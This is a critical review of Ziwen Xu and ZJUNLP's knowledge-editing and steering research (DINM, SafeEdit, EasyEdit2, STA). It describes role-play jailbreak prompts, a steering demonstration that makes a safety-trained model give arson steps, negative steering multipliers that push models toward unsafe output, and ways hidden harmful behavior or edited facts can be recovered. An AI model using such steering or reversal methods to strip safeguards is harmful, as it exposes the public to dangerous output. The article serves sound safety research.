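# Ziwen Xu and ZJUNLP's case for knowledge editing and steering as AI safety tools

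## What do Xu and ZJUNLP propose, and how do editing and steering work?

A large language model learns from a vast body of text to predict the next word, and what it has learned stays fixed after release. Some of it is wrong or soon goes out of date, and some of it lets the model help people do harm. Retraining a whole model to fix one fault is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for smaller interventions. Knowledge editing alters a specific fact or behavior by changing a small part of the trained model, usually some of its stored numbers. Steering leaves the stored numbers alone and changes the intermediate results the model computes while it runs.

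Ziwen Xu works on knowledge editing and steering in ZJUNLP, a language-processing group at Zhejiang University in China. Together, Xu's papers with the group make three claims for these methods as safety tools. The first is that targeted edits can detoxify a model, which here mostly means getting it to give safe answers to harmful requests. The second is that steering can control how a model behaves, from its refusals to its tone of voice. The third is that successive edits, made as errors are found, can keep a model correct after release.

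Xu appears to have written no single essay that makes the whole case. It is spread across research papers and *Take Control of What Your LLM Knows and Does*, a post that Xu, Ningyu Zhang, Jizhan Fang and Yunzhi Yao published on 15 July 2025 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The papers' claims belong jointly to their many authors.

Xu has a larger role in the group's steering work than in its editing work. The author page *Ziwen Xu* in the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research, lists Xu third of ten authors on the 2024 paper behind the detoxification claim, which introduced an editing method called DINM and a benchmark called SafeEdit. The claim about successive edits rests mainly on a method that Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed in *WISE*, on which Xu is fourth of nine authors. In the steering work, Xu is joint first author, listed second,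 on Steering Target Atoms (STA, 2025), and first author on the toolkit EasyEdit2 (2025), "Why Steering Works" (2026) and the benchmark SteerEval (2026). The steering papers are therefore a better guide to Xu's own thinking than the editing papers, whose claims are best read as the group's.

EvoHarmBench, the newest paper under Xu's name, appeared in the findings of EMNLP 2026, with Xu sixth of eleven authors. It tests the filters that platforms use to catch harmful content by rewriting the content over twelve rounds until it gets past them, and it involves no editing or steering. EvoHarmBench criticizes fixed test sets for missing this kind of adversary, and SafeEdit is a fixed test set.

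### Layers, weights and hidden states

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, self-attention adds information from the other tokens to each token's list, and a feed-forward network then transforms each list separately. A token's list at a given layer is called its hidden state, or activation. The weights are the numbers the layers use to transform the lists. The model computes new hidden states for each text using the same weights.

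Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, a survey with Xu as twelfth author, write the feed-forward step as

FFN(x) = ReLU(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

The network multiplies the incoming list x by a grid of weights W₁, adds some constants, sets every negative result to zero (the ReLU step), and multiplies by a second grid, W₂. Many editing methods change W₂ because an influential interpretation treats this formula as a kind of memory, in which W₁ detects patterns in the input and W₂ supplies the content that goes with each pattern. In Llama-2-7B, a Meta model that the group often experiments on, W₂ in a single layer has 11,008 rows and 4,096 columns. These hold about 45 million weights, less than one percent of the model's total.

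It is unclear how far the memory picture holds. Zhang and colleagues found that methods for locating a fact tend to pick out the area tied to the person or thing the fact is about, and miss the rest of the fact. They also cite researchers who doubt that these networks "store" knowledge in any ordinary sense.

### The arithmetic of an edit and of a steering vector

An edit replaces a grid of weights W with W + ΔW, where ΔW is a grid of small corrections. Methods differ in how they find ΔW. The simplest is to keep training one layer on the new answer. MEND trains a second network beforehand to turn a training signal into a suitable correction. ROME uses causal analysis to find which layer matters most when the model recalls a fact, then solves a least-squares problem for the change to that layer.

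Steering replaces a hidden state h with h + λv. The steering vector v is a direction that pushes the model toward some behavior, and the multiplier λ sets how strong the push is. One common method for computing v, Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), runs the model on pairs of examples, one that shows the behavior and one that doesn't, and subtracts the hidden states of the second from those of the first.

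Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. Across examples in which the model refuses a harmful request it averages (3, 1), and across examples in which the model complies it averages (1, 2). The vector toward refusal is then v = (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1). A new harmful request arrives and produces h = (1, 3). With λ = 1 the steered state is (1, 3) + (2, −1) = (3, 2), and the later layers carry on from there. With λ = 0.5 the push is gentler and gives (2, 2.5). With λ = −1 the result is (−1, 4), which lies further from refusal than where the model started. (These numbers are invented, and a real hidden state in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 of them.)

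Editing and steering both add something to a hidden state. When an input x passes through edited weights, the result is x(W + ΔW) = xW + xΔW, the old output plus a correction. The correction depends on the input, so a well-chosen ΔW adds a lot when the text concerns one particular person and next to nothing otherwise, whereas a simple steering vector adds the same λv to any text. This difference partly explains why editing developed around single facts and steering around general dispositions. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, build on the similarity and treat both as changes to the weights. Some existing methods fall between the two. GRACE, which researchers class as editing, leaves the weights alone and swaps in a stored hidden state whenever a query matches one of its entries.

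### What counts as a successful edit

Researchers judge an edit by three main criteria. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a critique from outside ZJUNLP, gives an example that illustrates all three. The edit is meant to make a model answer "Horacio Coppola" to the question "To whom was Grete Stern married?"

Reliability measures whether the edited model now gives that answer to that question. Generalization measures whether it also does so when the question is reworded as "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" A model that passes only the first test has learned little beyond the original wording. Locality measures whether unrelated answers stay the same, tested here by asking when the clock tower in London was built.

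The WISE paper, by Wang and colleagues, defines each criterion as a proportion. After T edits, reliability is the share of the T edited questions that the final model answers with the new target, and generalization is the same share for reworded versions of those questions. Locality is the share of unrelated questions on which the edited model gives the same answer as the unedited one, whether or not that answer is correct. If the original model had the wrong date for the clock tower, an edit that preserves the wrong date still counts as a success on locality.

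Some papers add a fourth criterion, portability, for questions that use the new fact as a step in reasoning, such as where Grete Stern's husband was born. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *EasyEdit*, measured all four for a range of methods on Llama-2-7B, using a standard question-answering dataset called ZsRE. Some of their results, in percent:

| Method | What it changes | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
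|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer (FT-L) | Weights | 56.94 | 52.02 | 96.32 | 51.03 |
| MEND | Weights | 94.24 | 90.27 | 97.04 | 56.95 |
| ROME | Weights | 92.45 | 87.04 | 99.63 | 57.47 |
| GRACE | Hidden states | 99.22 | 0.43 | 100.00 | 56.87 |
| IKE | The prompt | 100.00 | 99.98 | 69.19 | 67.56 |

GRACE almost always gives the edited answer to the exact question but rarely gives it when the question is reworded. IKE puts the new fact into the prompt, which works for every phrasing but changes nearly a third of the unrelated answers. A single success rate would not show either failure. MEND and ROME score well on the three main criteria, but their scores may be inflated, since Yang and colleagues later found that the field's usual way of scoring answers overstates how well edits work.

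### EasyEdit and EasyEdit2

Those measurements came from EasyEdit, a toolkit on which Xu was sixth author. By 2023 there were about a dozen editing methods, each with its own code and test conditions, so they were hard to compare. EasyEdit gave them a single interface. The user picks a model and a method, supplies a prompt and the desired answer, and gets back an edited model with its scores. In the worked example, MEND changes the answer to a question about the US president to Joe Biden. The user can either restore the original weights after each edit or let edits accumulate, and any test of repeated repair needs them to accumulate.

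According to the July 2025 post, a user can override a single fact "in seconds". That is roughly right. Wang and colleagues timed ten edits on a model with seven billion weights. MEND took 6.39 seconds and ROME took 187.90 seconds, or just under 19 seconds per edit. However, MEND is this fast only after its second network has been trained.

In *EasyEdit2*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented a second toolkit, for steering. One module generates steering vectors from examples, and another applies them using a layer and multiplier that the user chooses. A library holds ready-made vectors, and users can merge several into one. The toolkit also supports steering by prompt, which needs no vector. A short demonstration on ZJUNLP's website, *The EasyEdit2 Project*, builds a vector from a single pair of answers to "How do you feel now?", one full of joy and one denying any feelings. ZJUNLP describes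 the result as emotional responses "without affecting other responses". But a vector that is switched on acts on whatever the model is processing, and the demonstration itself applies this one to two new questions, one of them about the model's hobbies. The website reports no measurements of the vector's effect on other responses.

The EasyEdit2 paper reports an experiment in which Xu and colleagues built vectors from 2,000 online comments in a toxicity dataset, gave two models 1,200 prompts, and counted the outputs that an automatic toxicity scorer rated below 0.5. (This tests for offensive language, which is narrower than what the DINM paper calls detoxification.) Unsteered, Gemma-2-9B passed on 58.29% of prompts. CAA raised that to 64.72% and STA to 63.55%, while an automatically written prompt raised it only to 58.96%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the best result was 73.47%, from LM-Steer, a method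 that needs extra training, but the fluency score fell from 4.708 to 4.425. The gains are modest, since more than a third of Gemma's outputs still failed with CAA.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They note that prompts often do well with little effort, and that the finer control a multiplier gives "does not consistently improve performance". Raising the multiplier can make a model's behavior unstable, perhaps because one vector carries several competing aims. Their safety demonstration, awkwardly, makes a safe model unsafe. Asked for a guide to committing arson, the Gemma model refuses when unsteered but offers simple steps when steered. They explain that they demonstrated control this way because most current models are already safety-trained. They call for safeguards against such use, but the toolkit is open to anyone.

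The Hugging Face post assigns different uses to the two toolkits. EasyEdit, which the post calls EasyEdit1, makes "permanent" changes to the weights and suits outdated facts, sensitive data and toxic outputs. EasyEdit2 intervenes at run time, with a strength the user can adjust, and suits safety, style, persona and reasoning. These uses overlap. Both toolkits cover harmful output, and EasyEdit2 can also change factual answers. One example in the EasyEdit2 paper steers a model from naming Joe Biden as president to naming Donald Trump. The toolkits differ mainly in how long a change lasts and whether the user can adjust its strength afterward.

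That difference matters most for safety once a developer has released a model's weights. Zhang and colleagues argue in their survey that changes embedded in the weights "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to the model's weights". This is too strong, since anyone who has the weights can edit them again. But a steering vector offers even less protection, because whoever runs the model has to add it every time and can leave it out. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a drawback to permanent edits, which is that their side effects "are not under control" because nobody yet understands well enough what goes on inside these models.

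## Does editing a model's weights remove toxic behavior or only hide it?

If an edit removed harmful behavior from a model's weights, no rewording of a request could bring it back. ZJUNLP comes closest to claiming this for DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring), a method that edits one layer of a model using one example. In *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that ordinary safety training "may merely suppress" the harmful parts of a model, whereas DINM makes "permanent adjustments" that leave those parts less toxic. Their edited models resist many more attacks, but the evidence that the edits remove harmful behavior is weak, and later research mostly suggests that they hide it.

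### The SafeEdit benchmark

To build SafeEdit, the team asked GPT-4 for 540 harmful questions, 60 in each of nine categories, including illegal activity, physical harm, bias and privacy. One is about where to sell stolen art. The team also collected 48 attack prompts, texts that wrap around a harmful question to get a safety-trained model to answer it. Most rely on pretending, such as one in which a villain has captured the hero and explains his plan step by step.

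Each entry combines a question and an attack with a safe answer and an unsafe one. A test edits the model on one entry and then tries five inputs:

- the same question in the same attack
- the question with no attack
- the question in a new attack
- a new question in the same attack
- a new question in a new attack

The new attacks come from just three prompts that the team held out, so "unseen" covers a narrow range.

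The score is the share of answers that an automatic classifier labels safe. Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on answers from a set of 1,800 labeled by hand, and it reached about 97% accuracy on their test data. A safe label means only that an answer contains nothing harmful, so an answer can be labeled safe even if it is useless or gibberish.

### How DINM edits a model

DINM first picks a layer. It runs the model on the safe answer and on the unsafe answer, and measures how far apart the two hidden states are at each layer ℓ. It chooses the layer with the largest distance:

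ℓ_toxic = argmax over ℓ of ‖h_ℓ(safe) − h_ℓ(unsafe)‖₂

Wang and colleagues call W₂, the second weight matrix in that layer's feed-forward network, the toxic region. On Mistral-7B, the rule picked the last of the 32 layers for all 1,350 test entries. On LLaMA2-7B-Chat, it picked layer 29 for 1,147 of them and layer 30 or 32 for the rest. These consistently late choices may not reflect toxicity. Each layer adds to the running hidden state, so the distance between any two texts may tend to grow with depth, whether or not either text is toxic. Running the same rule on pairs of harmless answers would show whether it picks late layers even when neither answer is toxic.

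DINM then freezes every other weight and adjusts W₂ over ten training steps, so as to reduce a total loss:

L_edit = −log P_new(Y_safe | X, S)

L_keep = KL( P_new(· | q, S) ‖ P_old(· | q, S) )

L_total = 0.1 × L_edit + L_keep

Here X is the attack and Y_safe is the safe answer, so L_edit falls as the edited model becomes more likely to refuse. The second term helps preserve normal behavior. For an ordinary request q, it computes the KL divergence, which measures how far the edited model's word probabilities have moved from the original's and is zero when they are the same. S is a short safety prompt that DINM appends to every query, beginning "If the user's request is reasonable, give the correct answer".

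The method uses the unsafe answer only to help choose the layer. Training then makes a refusal more likely, but nothing in the loss rewards the model for losing the ability to produce the unsafe answer.

### Results on unseen attacks

DINM produced large gains with only ten training steps on a single example. It raised LLaMA2-7B-Chat's average share of safe answers from 43.51% to 86.74% and Mistral-7B's from 47.30% to 96.84% over the four inputs that differ from the edited one. The best rival editing methods averaged 74.04% on LLaMA2 and 66.12% on Mistral. On new questions in new attacks, DINM raised LLaMA2's share from 21.15% to 77.54%.

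Wang and colleagues also compared DINM with two standard forms of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on good answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On a separate test set, DINM averaged 97.12% on Mistral and DPO averaged 93.70%. On LLaMA2, DINM scored 92.20% according to the main text but 88.23% according to the appendix, which averages what should be the same three runs. Both figures are higher than DPO's 84.20%. The Mistral comparison is weak, though, because SFT and DPO badly damaged the model, cutting its question-answering score from 51.24 to 10.25 and 6.12 respectively.

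An edit on one category of harm also worked on the other eight, with defense above 95% on Mistral in every case. Wang and colleagues suggest that different kinds of harm trigger the same region of the model. But a model that had learned to refuse almost everything would produce the same result.

### What the edits cost

Wang and colleagues measured side effects in three ways. The question-answering score is the percentage of trivia questions the model gets right. The summarization score measures word overlap between the model's summary and a reference summary. The fluency score is based on short word sequences and drops when a text repeats itself.

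| Model | Question answering | Summarization | Fluency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, unedited | 55.15 | 22.29 | 6.66 | 28.03 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, DINM | 53.37 | 20.22 | 5.28 | 26.29 |
| Mistral-7B, unedited | 51.24 | 16.43 | 5.34 | 24.34 |
| Mistral-7B, DINM | 47.53 | 13.01 | 4.58 | 21.71 |

They call the overall impact "relatively minor". The average understates the impact because it combines scores on different scales. LLaMA2 lost about a fifth of its fluency, but this lowered the average by less than half a point. Even if fluency had fallen to zero, the average would have dropped by only 2.2 points.

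The edited models' answers show the problems that the fluency score reflected. When asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, edited models usually apologized and said they had no opinions. Wang and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the edited example. They also report that models edited with DINM tend to repeat themselves. In one case, an edited Mistral correctly declined to help sell stolen art, then repeatedly stated that such sales are illegal.

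In *Adaptive Detoxification*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared each model's answers to harmless instructions before and after editing, on a scale where 100 means the same meaning. DINM scored 66.16 on a Mistral chat model, 13.55 on LLaMA2 and 3.92 on LLaMA3-8B. When asked what food to make for a sick girlfriend, the edited LLaMA3 refused and then apologized in a loop.

Standard tests barely showed this. On the same LLaMA3 model, question answering fell from 64.83 to 62.98 and summarization from 25.81 to 25.18, while fluency fell from 7.89 to 1.20. Wang and colleagues averaged the three scores, and that average fell only about three points, from 32.84 to 29.79, even though the model could hardly follow an instruction.

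Lu and colleagues are promoting a rival method, ToxEdit, which scored 95.36 for similarity on LLaMA3. It keeps the original W₂ alongside an edited copy and sends only requests that a classifier flags as harmful through the copy. ToxEdit is therefore not designed to remove toxic behavior, and it does less damage. When Lu and colleagues took out the classifier and sent every request through the edited copy, similarity fell to 6.71.

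Broken output can also inflate the safety score. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran DINM on six models and counted repetitive answers separately from unsafe ones. Unsafe answers almost disappeared, but Llama3-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-7B now produced almost nothing but repetition. One such answer, which a classifier labels safe, repeats the word "Car" over and over. Dong and colleagues call this pseudo-detoxification, and only Qwen2-7B avoided it.

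That comparison is somewhat unfair to DINM on Mistral, because Dong and colleagues used a learning rate (the size of each training step) 50 times the one Wang and colleagues had chosen for that model. However, Dong's team also tried lower rates, including the original one, and found that they did not meaningfully detoxify Mistral. This is hard to reconcile with ZJUNLP's own scores, though the two teams used different classifiers and test samples.

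They also edited models in English and attacked them in eight other languages. For most models, the defense did not transfer well to those languages, and Qwen2-7B was again the main exception. If an edit had removed the harmful behavior, translating the attack should not bring it back.

### How much of the defense is in the weights?

Wang and colleagues reran DINM with parts removed. The averages below cover all five inputs, including the edited one, so they differ slightly from those above. All figures are percentages of safe answers.

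| Version | Mistral, average | Mistral, new question and attack | LLaMA2, average | LLaMA2, new question and attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 46.10 | 48.70 | 43.70 | 21.15 |
| Safety prompt, no edit | 71.64 | 74.81 | 64.75 | 55.33 |
| Edit, no safety prompt | 80.33 | 60.60 | 81.74 | 52.17 |
| Full DINM | 96.55 | 93.59 | 88.59 | 77.54 |
| Full DINM, random layer | 67.88 | 62.07 | 80.26 | 60.07 |
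| Full DINM, no KL term | 97.40 | 93.37 | 89.96 | 76.67 |

The choice of layer clearly matters on Mistral. Editing layer 1, the randomly chosen layer, protected the model less well than the safety prompt alone. Layers 15 and 31 did better, at 76.73% and 77.57%, but fell far short of layer 32. The choice mattered less on LLaMA2. The KL term seems to have little effect. Without it, question-answering scores fell by about 1.5 points on Mistral and rose by about 1.4 on LLaMA2.

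The safety prompt accounts for much of the gain. The prompt alone protected both models better than the edit alone against new questions in new attacks. On Mistral, full DINM added about 45 points to the unedited score, compared with about 12 for the edit without the prompt. The rest of the gain depends on the prompt, which someone has to add every time, as with a steering vector.

The edit by itself also seems to generalize narrowly. Without the safety prompt, edited Mistral gave safe answers to 99.06% of the attacks used for editing and 95.40% of new questions wrapped in the same attack, but to only 63.76% of the original questions wrapped in a new attack. LLaMA2 shows the same pattern, with 98.91% for a new question and 63.04% for a new attack. The edited models seem to have learned to recognize a particular attack prompt more than to avoid a kind of harm.

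### The evidence for removal

The idea that safety training only suppresses toxicity comes from Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads hidden states, to tell toxic online comments from ordinary ones. They used it to find weights that promote toxic words in GPT-2 medium, a small early model. DPO cut the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, but those weights hardly changed. Small adjustments across many layers had shifted the hidden states so that they no longer triggered the toxic weights. A minor change to the model brought the score back to 0.458. Lee and colleagues asked whether an algorithm could eliminate toxic regions instead of bypassing them, which DINM attempts to do.

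To find out whether it succeeded, Wang and colleagues trained a similar probe on Mistral and compared W₂ with the probe before and after each treatment. DINM reduced the toxicity of the region by 2.72%, while SFT and DPO left it almost unchanged. SFT and DPO considerably shifted the activations entering the region, while DINM did not shift them at all. They conclude that SFT and DPO bypass the toxic region, while DINM reduces the toxicity inside it.

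The zero shift follows from DINM's design, so it is not evidence for this conclusion. The activations entering W₂ depend only on the input and the weights before W₂, which DINM freezes. Filling W₂ with random numbers would also give a shift of zero. SFT and DPO spread their changes over the whole model, so one would expect any single matrix to change little, and that result is also weak evidence.

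The 2.72% reduction is small to explain a rise in defense from 47.30% to 96.84%. The probe was also trained on rude and abusive comments, whereas SafeEdit mostly tests whether a model will help with something harmful. A harmful answer, such as instructions for selling stolen art, can be polite. And since the edit on Mistral is in the last layer, the 31 layers before it process any given text exactly as they did before, so whatever they contribute to a harmful answer remains.

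Wang and colleagues are more careful in the body of the paper than in its summary. In the body, they call their account "a hypothetical mechanism" and say that DINM reduces toxicity only "to a certain extent". *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study, omits these qualifications and presents the DINM analysis as one that "demonstrates" the contrast between suppression and permanent change.

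Later work also casts doubt on the idea of a single toxic region. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which Lee co-authored, studied four models, including Mistral-7B, and found that the most toxic neurons explain only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest comes from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons, about half of which move away from toxicity while the others move toward it. This corrects Lee's earlier account of DPO and makes it unlikely that editing one matrix in one layer would remove toxicity.

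### Can the old behavior come back?

A more direct test of removal is to try to restore the behavior after the edit. Lu and Dong judged DINM by its outputs, so the closest evidence on recovery comes from edits to facts and from unlearning, which tries to make models forget chosen material.

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited facts into several models and then trained the models further on unrelated data. The success rate of one set of 1,000 edits to Llama2 fell from 93.23% to 50.45%. Other edits barely changed. For example, the success rate of 1,000 edits made to the older model GPT-J with the method MEMIT went from 99.10% to 98.74%. So an edit to the weights can last, but it can also fade when developers fine-tune the model after release, as they often do, even if nobody is trying to remove the edit.

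A model can also retain the original facts after an edit. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) developed a way to undo factual edits using only the edited weights, as a defense against malicious editing. They recovered the original answer in up to 94% of cases on GPT-2 XL, about 80% on Llama 3 and 63% on Qwen2.5. DINM changes a matrix differently from the edits they mainly studied, so it may be harder to reverse.

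Unlearning is a closer parallel in purpose, and its record is poor. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports that widely used unlearning methods create neurons that hide knowledge instead of erasing it, and that further training can recover the hidden knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which more than 88% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge came back.

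In the broadest audit, *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 398 models that other researchers had trained to forget facts about fictional authors. They checked whether traces of the forgotten content still appeared in a model's middle layers, using only questions where the model no longer gave that content. In 85% of the models, traces appeared more often than in a model that had never seen the material. The more traces a model retained, the faster and more fully the knowledge returned under further training. One method, NPO, did much better. About half of its models showed traces no more often than the model that had never seen the material, so genuine forgetting may be possible.

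Song and colleagues then trained models to score well on the audit itself. The scores improved, but more of the knowledge came back afterward, because the training had made it harder for the audit to detect. DINM did not train against its probe, but the result suggests that a lower reading on an internal measure should not be taken as proof of deletion.

Stronger edits don't reliably remove what weaker ones only hide, either. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) describes models that first stop reproducing the target text but retain much of its content, and show deeper forgetting only after larger changes to the weights. But *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) attributes the robustness of strongly unlearned models mainly to "behavioral rigidity", meaning that the models become less responsive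 to what the user says without necessarily losing the knowledge. Dong and colleagues similarly found that stronger DINM edits led to fewer unsafe answers and more repetition.

Steering, which changes hidden states directly, has the same problem. According to *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), steering-based unlearning can reduce the expression of sensitive content without guaranteeing that the information has left the model's hidden states.

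## How far can steering control a model before it does damage?

Experiments by Xu and ZJUNLP show that moderate steering makes models resist many more attacks. Steering too strongly makes the output incoherent, and an ordinary prompt works better than steering when the desired behavior is very specific.

### Steering Target Atoms

A hidden state mixes many concepts, so a CAA vector built from safe and unsafe answers also picks up anything else that differs between them. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, try to build a cleaner vector with Steering Target Atoms (STA). They use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separately trained network that rewrites a hidden state h as a few active features out of many:

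a = JumpReLU(hW_enc + b_enc)

h ≈ aW_dec + b_dec

The first line encodes the hidden state as a long list of features, a, most of which are zero. The second turns the features back into an approximate hidden state. Each row of W_dec is the direction that one feature contributes.

STA runs the model on safe and unsafe answers to the same questions. For each feature, it computes how much stronger the feature is in the safe answers and how much more often it is active in them. STA keeps a feature only if both differences reach a threshold. It sets the rest to zero, decodes what remains into a vector with the second formula, and adds that vector to the hidden state, scaled by the multiplier λ. Removing the frequency test lowers defense on SafeEdit from 95.78% to 90.89%, while removing the strength test lowers it by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

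These results are for Gemma-2-9B-it, the instruction-following version of Google's model. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems, and MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam. All figures are percentages.

| Method | SafeEdit defense | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 70.37 | 75.66 | 72.06 |
| Automatically written prompt | 75.56 | 75.66 | 70.79 |
| Handwritten safety prompt | 78.74 | 74.83 | 71.07 |
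| CAA | 91.48 | 75.21 | 70.77 |
| STA | 95.78 | 71.65 | 70.27 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 91.41 | 76.50 | 72.13 |
| DPO | 98.52 | 75.36 | 72.03 |

STA has the best defense of any method that leaves the weights unchanged. But it was meant to reduce side effects, and it damages math more than CAA does. It lowers the GSM8K score by four points, while CAA lowers it by less than half a point. STA also did more damage to math than CAA on the other two models. On Llama-3.1-8B, its defense was only about two points better than CAA's (70.81% against 68.67%), and its math score was five points worse. Wang and colleagues scaled the two vectors to the same length, so the gap isn't simply due to STA having a larger vector. They call the side effects "minor" based on an average that mixes percentages with fluency scores, as the DINM paper did.

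DPO beats STA on both safety and math here, although it requires training the model. On the base version of Gemma, which has had no instruction training, STA scores higher on safety, with 89.93% to DPO's 81.48%. Steering also needs very little data, and four examples were enough to raise the base model's defense from 62.30% to 74.60%.

The benchmark *AxBench* (2025) reported that even simple baselines steer models better than SAEs do. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this finding, and their results partly support it. An SAE baseline without STA's feature selection scored 90.74% on SafeEdit, slightly below CAA. On a test of preference for short-term rewards, CAA, the SAE baseline and STA all scored 74.

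Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer a partial rebuttal in *Steering LLMs?*, where they found that SAEs come close to LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, when a supervised procedure selects and labels the features. STA also selects features using labeled examples, so its safety results fit this finding. Even so, a developer who cares about math might reasonably prefer CAA, which needs no SAE.

### Does a vector work better than a prompt?

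The two prompts in the table may simply have been poor ones. For a fairer comparison, Wang and colleagues turned the prompts into vectors. They ran Gemma on a safety prompt followed by a space, then on the space alone, and used CAA or STA to build a vector from the difference in hidden states at the space. Under the SafeEdit attacks, these vectors defended the model significantly better than the prompts they came from.

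Wang and colleagues explain this through the model's self-attention. Earlier research suggests that attack prompts work partly by drawing attention away from the harmful question inside them. Steering increased the model's attention to the question more steadily across attacks than prompting did. Wang and colleagues suggest that a prompt's influence may fade as it passes through the layers, whereas a steering vector acts directly at a chosen layer.

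This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation. Whatever makes a steered model refuse might also make it attend to the question. A better test would raise the attention without steering and see whether refusals follow. The comparison also favors vectors, because a developer can amplify a vector but not a prompt. With multipliers between −3 and 3, the vector made from the automatic prompt changed defense by −8.97 to +29.63 points, and the largest gain brought Gemma to exactly 100%.

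### Turning up the multiplier

Wang and colleagues varied the steering multiplier from −10 to 10, with negative values pushing the model toward unsafe answers. Defense ranged from 16.60% to 100%, compared with only 58.80% to 83.40% for prompts containing up to 16 examples of good or bad behavior. But some of the 100% scores came from broken text, a problem DINM also had. Below −8, where the model should have been most harmful, defense returned to 100% because the model repeated harmless tokens. Above 5, defense also reached 100%, but fluency dropped sharply.

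Wang and colleagues recommend multipliers from 0 to 6 to preserve fluency, but they also report that fluency collapses in a region that overlaps the top of that range. A limit of 5 therefore looks safer for this model. The limit will differ for other models and vectors.

The multiplier can also control how long a model reasons. The team built a CAA vector from a single example, a short and a long answer to "1 + 1 =", and used it to shorten or lengthen a reasoning model's answers to math problems. They report that the model stayed accurate, but they tested only 20 problems, five times each. At a multiplier of −2, the model tended to repeat its solutions until it reached the 3,000-token limit.

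### One formula for tuning and steering

In "Why Steering Works", Xu and colleagues try to explain why stronger steering does more damage. They begin by writing three kinds of intervention as one formula. A linear layer multiplies its input h by weights W and adds constants b, called biases. An intervention changes one or both:

h_next = h(W + m₁ΔW) + (b + m₂Δb)

The multipliers m₁ and m₂ set the strength. Ordinary weight tuning changes W and b. LoRA changes only W and saves memory by building ΔW as the product of two much smaller matrices. A steering vector changes only the constants b, because the same vector is added to every output.

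The algebra is simple, but it doesn't show that the three behave alike, so Xu and colleagues measured how each affects preference and utility. Preference is the model's tendency toward a target concept, and utility is its ability to produce a coherent answer that does the task. If the target is positivity and the task is a restaurant review, a glowing review has high preference and high utility. A scathing but readable review has low preference and high utility, and a jumble of happy words has low utility.

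For each question they take one answer that shows the concept and a matched answer that shows the opposite. They feed the model the words of each answer and record its loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to that answer. With L_p for the target answer and L_n for the opposite, the two measures are:

preference = L_n − L_p

utility = log[ (e^(−L_p) + e^(−L_n)) / (1 − e^(−L_p) − e^(−L_n)) ]

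Preference and utility are both log-odds, which are zero at even odds and negative when something is less likely than not. Preference compares the probabilities of the two answers, while utility compares their combined probability with that of everything else the model might write.

Suppose the losses are 2 for the target answer and 3 for the opposite. Preference is 3 − 2 = 1. The answers have probabilities of about 13.5% and 5.0%, or 18.5% together, which gives a utility of about −1.48. If steering changes the losses to 2.5 and 5, preference rises to 2.5, but the combined probability falls to 8.9% and utility to about −2.33. Preference rises even though the target answer becomes less likely, dropping from 13.5% to 8.2%, because the opposite answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

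This utility score is a rough measure of usefulness. It counts only two particular answers, so it falls when a model switches to a different but equally good answer. Xu and colleagues also allow average loss per token when the answers differ in length. The two terms in the formula are then no longer probabilities of whole answers, and the formula is undefined if they add up to more than 1.

### Why too much steering breaks a model

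Xu and colleagues ran the three interventions on Gemma-2-9B-it and Qwen2.5-7B, using tests of psychopathy and power-seeking along with ten concepts from AxBench. The curves had similar shapes. As the multiplier grew, preference changed almost linearly at first, then the curve bent and leveled off. Utility was highest when the multiplier was near zero and fell as it moved away in either direction.

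Their explanation is that training confines a model's activations to a small region of the space of possible hidden states, which they call the activation manifold. Later layers have learned to read hidden states from this region. A small push stays close to it, and a larger one produces hidden states that those layers can't interpret reliably. They describe the loss with a function D(m), which is near 1 close to the manifold and shrinks with distance:

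D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)^(−p)

Here m₀ is the multiplier at which the steered state meets the manifold, L sets how far steering can go before the decline becomes noticeable, and p sets how steep the decline is. Each has one value for positive multipliers and another for negative ones. Preference is modeled as (αm + β)D(m) + c, where steering adds a linear gain αm and the decay D(m) reduces it. The model for utility includes only the decay, without the gain.

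The formulas describe the measured curves very well, with an R² above 0.95 in most cases, where 1 is a perfect fit. The fit is weaker evidence for the manifold, because Xu and colleagues never measured how far steered states were from it. They inferred D(m) from the same curves it is supposed to explain, and the preference formula has nine adjustable numbers, so it could fit many smooth curves.

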